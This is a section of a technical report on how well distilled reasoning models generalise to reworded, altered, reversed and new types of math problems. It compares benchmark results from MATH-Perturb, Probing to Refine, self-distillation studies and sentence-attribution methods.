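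## Rephrased, altered and novel problems

A model can reach a right answer by working the problem out or by following a solution it has seen before. Researchers try to tell the two apart by changing the problem, mainly in four ways. The table applies each change to a short puzzle about a family in which Alice is a girl and all the children have the same parents.

| Version | Puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
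| Original | Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister. How many sisters does each brother have? | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| New wording or numbers | Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Old method fails | Alice has 4 brothers and 1 sister. How many sisters does her sister have? | 1 |
| Reversed | Each of Alice's 4 brothers has 2 sisters. How many sisters does Alice have? | 2 − 1 = 1 |
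| New type | In how many orders can the 4 boys and 2 girls line up if the girls stand together? | 5! × 2 = 240 |

A model that has only learned to add one will still answer correctly when the numbers change, but it will get the question about Alice's sister wrong. The line-up puzzle is new only to a student that has never trained on counting problems. Such problems are common in competition math, so it is hard to find a type of problem that is certain to be new to a model.

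Distilled students often score lower on altered problems, but the model a student started from may drop just as much. Let $o$ be a score on the original problems and $v$ the score on the altered ones, with $D$ for the distilled student and $S$ for its starting model. The part of the drop that distillation added is

$$E = (o_D - v_D) - (o_S - v_S)$$

If the student drops from 90% to 78% and its starting model drops from 60% to 45%, then $E$ is 12 − 15 = −3, so the student is slightly less fragile than its starting model.

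No published test seems to give all four scores for DeepSeek's R1 students or the OpenThinker models on MATH-Perturb or GSM-Symbolic, two well-known sets of altered math problems. The closest evidence comes from puzzles like the one above.

### New names and numbers

*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) introduced puzzle templates in which the wording and numbers change but the reasoning stays the same. *OpenThoughts* (2025), from the project behind the OpenThinker models, tested distilled models on six variations of a template about friends. Each model answered each variation 100 times at temperature 0.1. OpenThinker-32B was right almost every time on two variations and almost never on another.

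With 100 answers, the standard error of a score is at most 5 points, so sampling noise can't explain that difference. The low temperature may exaggerate it, though. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two tokens to the power $1/T$. Suppose the answer depends on a choice between two tokens, and the model would choose the correct one with probability 0.55 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it chooses that token 88% of the time. If a rewording lowers the probability at temperature 1 to 0.45, the model chooses the correct token only 12% of the time at temperature 0.1, so a slight change in preference can cause a large drop in the score.

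The available comparisons don't suggest that distillation is the main cause of the uneven scores. Scores varied as much for students trained only by SFT, such as s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, as for models that also had RL, such as QwQ-32B. *Alice in Wonderland* also found that 32-billion-parameter students did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, and that R1's scores across the variations were distributed much like those of the larger students. The students may therefore have inherited some of the unevenness from their teacher. The students' average scores were well above those of much larger conventional models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

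*OpenThoughts* describes o3-mini's scores as much steadier than the students', while *Alice in Wonderland* groups o3-mini with the models that have similar patterns.

GSM-Symbolic makes the same kind of change to grade-school word problems. As *Reason from Future* (2025) explains, one set swaps names and quantities, and two others add one or two conditions. Llama3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, lost accuracy on all three, so this fragility isn't limited to models trained on distilled reasoning traces. Training can reduce it. *AbstRaL* (2025) uses RL to teach models to restate a problem in abstract symbols, which a separate program then solves. With this method, models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters lost less accuracy when names and numbers changed than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

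Newer tests change problems in more ways. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes problems with typos, irrelevant details or a missing premise that makes them unsolvable. Its examples of lower scores come from frontier models, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation either.

### Changes that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters 279 competition problems in two ways. The original method still works after the simple change but not after the hard one. The table gives percentages for some of the models, all from early 2025 or before.

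| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

The two models that reason at length, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, lost 14 to 16 points on the hard changes, while the other three lost 24 to 32. Long reasoning may therefore help when a familiar method fails, but nobody seems to have checked whether distilled students share this advantage. A hard change can also make a problem more difficult for any solver, so part of the loss is not evidence that the models memorized methods.

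Contamination is another possible explanation. If a model has trained on the original problems, its score on them will be too high and will drop on altered versions even if its reasoning is sound. Distillation can add to contamination, because the traces may include a test problem along with the teacher's solution. That would raise $o_D$ and make $E$ positive without any loss of reasoning ability.

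*MATH-Perturb* allows a rough check for contamination because some of its problems come from the public training half of the MATH dataset and the rest from the test half. After the simple change, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL fell from 42.7% to 35.4% on problems from the training half but rose from 29.6% to 30.4% on those from the test half. Seven other models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, also did relatively worse on the training half. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could slightly harder altered problems in the training half, since all eight models answered the same problems. With the hard changes, four of the eight models lost more on the training half and four on the test half, so contamination of this kind probably doesn't explain the large losses.

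Scores on small benchmarks are noisy. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites problems from AIME 2024 and another competition to make them harder. On the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from which DeepSeek built its 7B student, fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. That is a relative drop of 80%, but only from five problems solved to one. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, a loss of three problems.

### Reversed questions

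Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing to Refine* that distillation amplifies failures to generalize. Their main example is reversed questions. A student may work out that 5 − 2 leaves 3 apples but fail to work back from the 3 apples to the 5. They chart the scores of students and their teacher, Gemini-1.5-Pro, on ordinary test questions and on versions that probe the reasoning behind them. But they give no teacher score on GSM8K-Reversal, their test of reversed word problems, so the size of any gap between teacher and student on reversed questions is unknown.

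The published scores allow a comparison with the students' starting models. The students learned from short worked solutions, not long traces. In the table, "ordinary distillation" means SFT on the teacher's solutions. The last column, calculated for this report, is the difference between the two scores.

| Student | GSM8K | GSM8K-Reversal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct**, before | 90.90 | 75.10 | 15.80 |
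| Ordinary distillation | 86.20 | 78.45 | 7.75 |
| Probes and RL | 91.46 | 86.22 | 5.24 |
| **Gemma-7B-it**, before | 41.09 | 17.37 | 23.72 |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.24 | 26.05 | 26.19 |
| Probes and RL | 65.27 | 34.88 | 30.39 |

Ordinary distillation improved both students on reversed questions. For Qwen, $E$ is 7.75 − 15.80, or about −8, although the gap narrowed partly because Qwen scored lower on the original questions. For Gemma, $E$ is about +2.5, small enough to be chance with 777 reversed questions. These results don't support the claim that distillation makes the reversal problem worse, at least compared with the model before distillation.

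The proposed remedy is more successful. The teacher writes up to ten kinds of probe for each training question, such as asking why subtraction is the right operation or what would change if a condition were different. The student first trains on the teacher's answers to these. In the RL stage it answers five probes in a row and then the original question, and earns a reward if that last answer is right. It also gets a bonus if five probes help more than two. With $P_5$ and $P_2$ as the shares of correct final answers after five and two probes, the condition is

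$$P_5 > 1.05 \times P_2$$

If the student is right 60% of the time after two probes, it must be right more than 63% of the time after five. There are no probes at test time.

This method beat ordinary distillation on reversed questions by about 8 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. It also beat RevThink, an earlier method that trains students directly on reversed questions, by 4 to 5 points. But some probes require the student to work backwards, so practice at reversal may explain part of the gain.

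The bonus accounts for less of the improvement than the overall results suggest. With it, Qwen's average on the eight benchmarks whose subjects it had trained on rose from 81.2% to 82.5%. Gemma's average rose from 61.8% to 67.2%, but about half of that gain came from GSM8K, where Gemma's score rose from 43.0% to 65.3%.

### Learning from answers written with the solution in view

New problems can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show in training scores. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model is its own teacher. The teacher copy is given extra information, such as a worked solution, that the student copy doesn't have. The on-policy version works like ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is this better-informed copy, frozen before training, instead of a stronger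 model.

The team first examined how the extra information affects the model's writing. They gave DeepSeek's 7B student 100 problems that it solved in 12.5% to 50% of attempts, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Information in the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
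| Plus a solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Plus a response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Plus the full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. One copy was trained on responses written when the model was given only the problem, and another on responses written when it was also given the full solution.

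| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses to the problem alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model wrote both training sets, and every response was correct. Training on one set did almost no harm, but training on the other cut the model's AIME score by more than half. This refines the idea, from the revised version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, that training on a model's own text protects its abilities. The text may also have to be something the model would write from the question alone.

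Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing doubt. A model given the solution has no need to express doubt, and a student trained to copy its confidence will commit to a wrong approach when it isn't given the solution. To test this, they trained the same model by RL and penalised the ten words even in correct responses. Its responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also discourages ordinary uses of words such as "might" and "check".

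The responses written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, and they may include a key step without showing how to find it. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain a 35-point loss on AIME, since other students lost only a few points when trained on a separate teacher's traces that had been compressed just as heavily. To separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of omitting steps, someone could train a student on responses that derive every step but express no doubt.

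In the on-policy version, self-distillation with the full solution lowered the 7B model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% and its AMC 2023 score by about 15%. RL on the same problems raised its AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the trace was removed from the teacher's information, self-distillation still lowered the model's score, but by less.

Earlier work found that self-distillation makes models' responses shorter and more accurate in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions covered only six types, which appeared in both training and testing, and that the programming test reused the 131 training problems. They tested the effect of variety by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and made responses as much as eight times shorter. But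 scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 fell most with the smallest training sets. RL did better on both tests as the number of training problems grew.

These tests contain new problems but stay within competition math, so they don't show how self-distillation affects wholly new types of problem. Ordinary distillation can carry over to some less familiar forms of math, as it did to Chinese problems and long chains of problems for students with same-origin teachers.

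### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Scores don't show whether a student facing a new problem reasons like its teacher or falls back on its old habits. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tested this sentence by sentence. They had a distilled student answer a question, then measured how likely each sentence was under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. Each model read the same preceding text. For a sentence of $K$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the sentence's score is their geometric mean:

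$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right)$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. The scores sort sentences into four types, shown here with invented numbers.

| Type | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sentence: much likelier under the teacher than under the old student | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Student sentence: much likelier under the old student than under the teacher | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
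| Shared sentence: about equally likely under all three | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Boosted sentence: similar under the teacher and the old student, but changed by distillation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The team applied this to AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond responses from DeepSeek's 7B student, a newer 8B DeepSeek student and a 32B LIMO model. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the total. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. So the students didn't simply return to their old behaviour on test questions, though they could already have written much of their output before distillation.

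As a check, the team traced their own student model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1, but substituted gpt-oss-120b for the real teacher. The share of sentences attributed to the teacher dropped sharply, so the method detects more than general similarity between strong models.

For the 7B and 8B students, correct responses contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones, while boosted sentences were more common in incorrect responses. In the LIMO model, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation also activates habits the student already had, some of them unhelpful. The link between teacher sentences and correct answers doesn't prove that one causes the other. A strong teacher will tend to give correct steps a high probability wherever the student learned them, and students may follow their teacher more easily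 on easy problems.

Some of the labels may also be misleading. Nearly every sentence that DeepSeek's 7B student wrote after about 4,000 tokens counted as a teacher sentence. The student's starting model could handle only about 4,000 tokens, so it may have given a low probability to any sentence beyond that point, including ones it would have given a higher probability earlier.

The team then used the method to choose training data, keeping the teacher response with the most teacher sentences for each problem. With R1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the student averaged 58.7% on four math benchmarks, compared with 56.2% when responses were chosen at random. Choosing the longest response gave 57.9%, so length could account for about two thirds of the gain.
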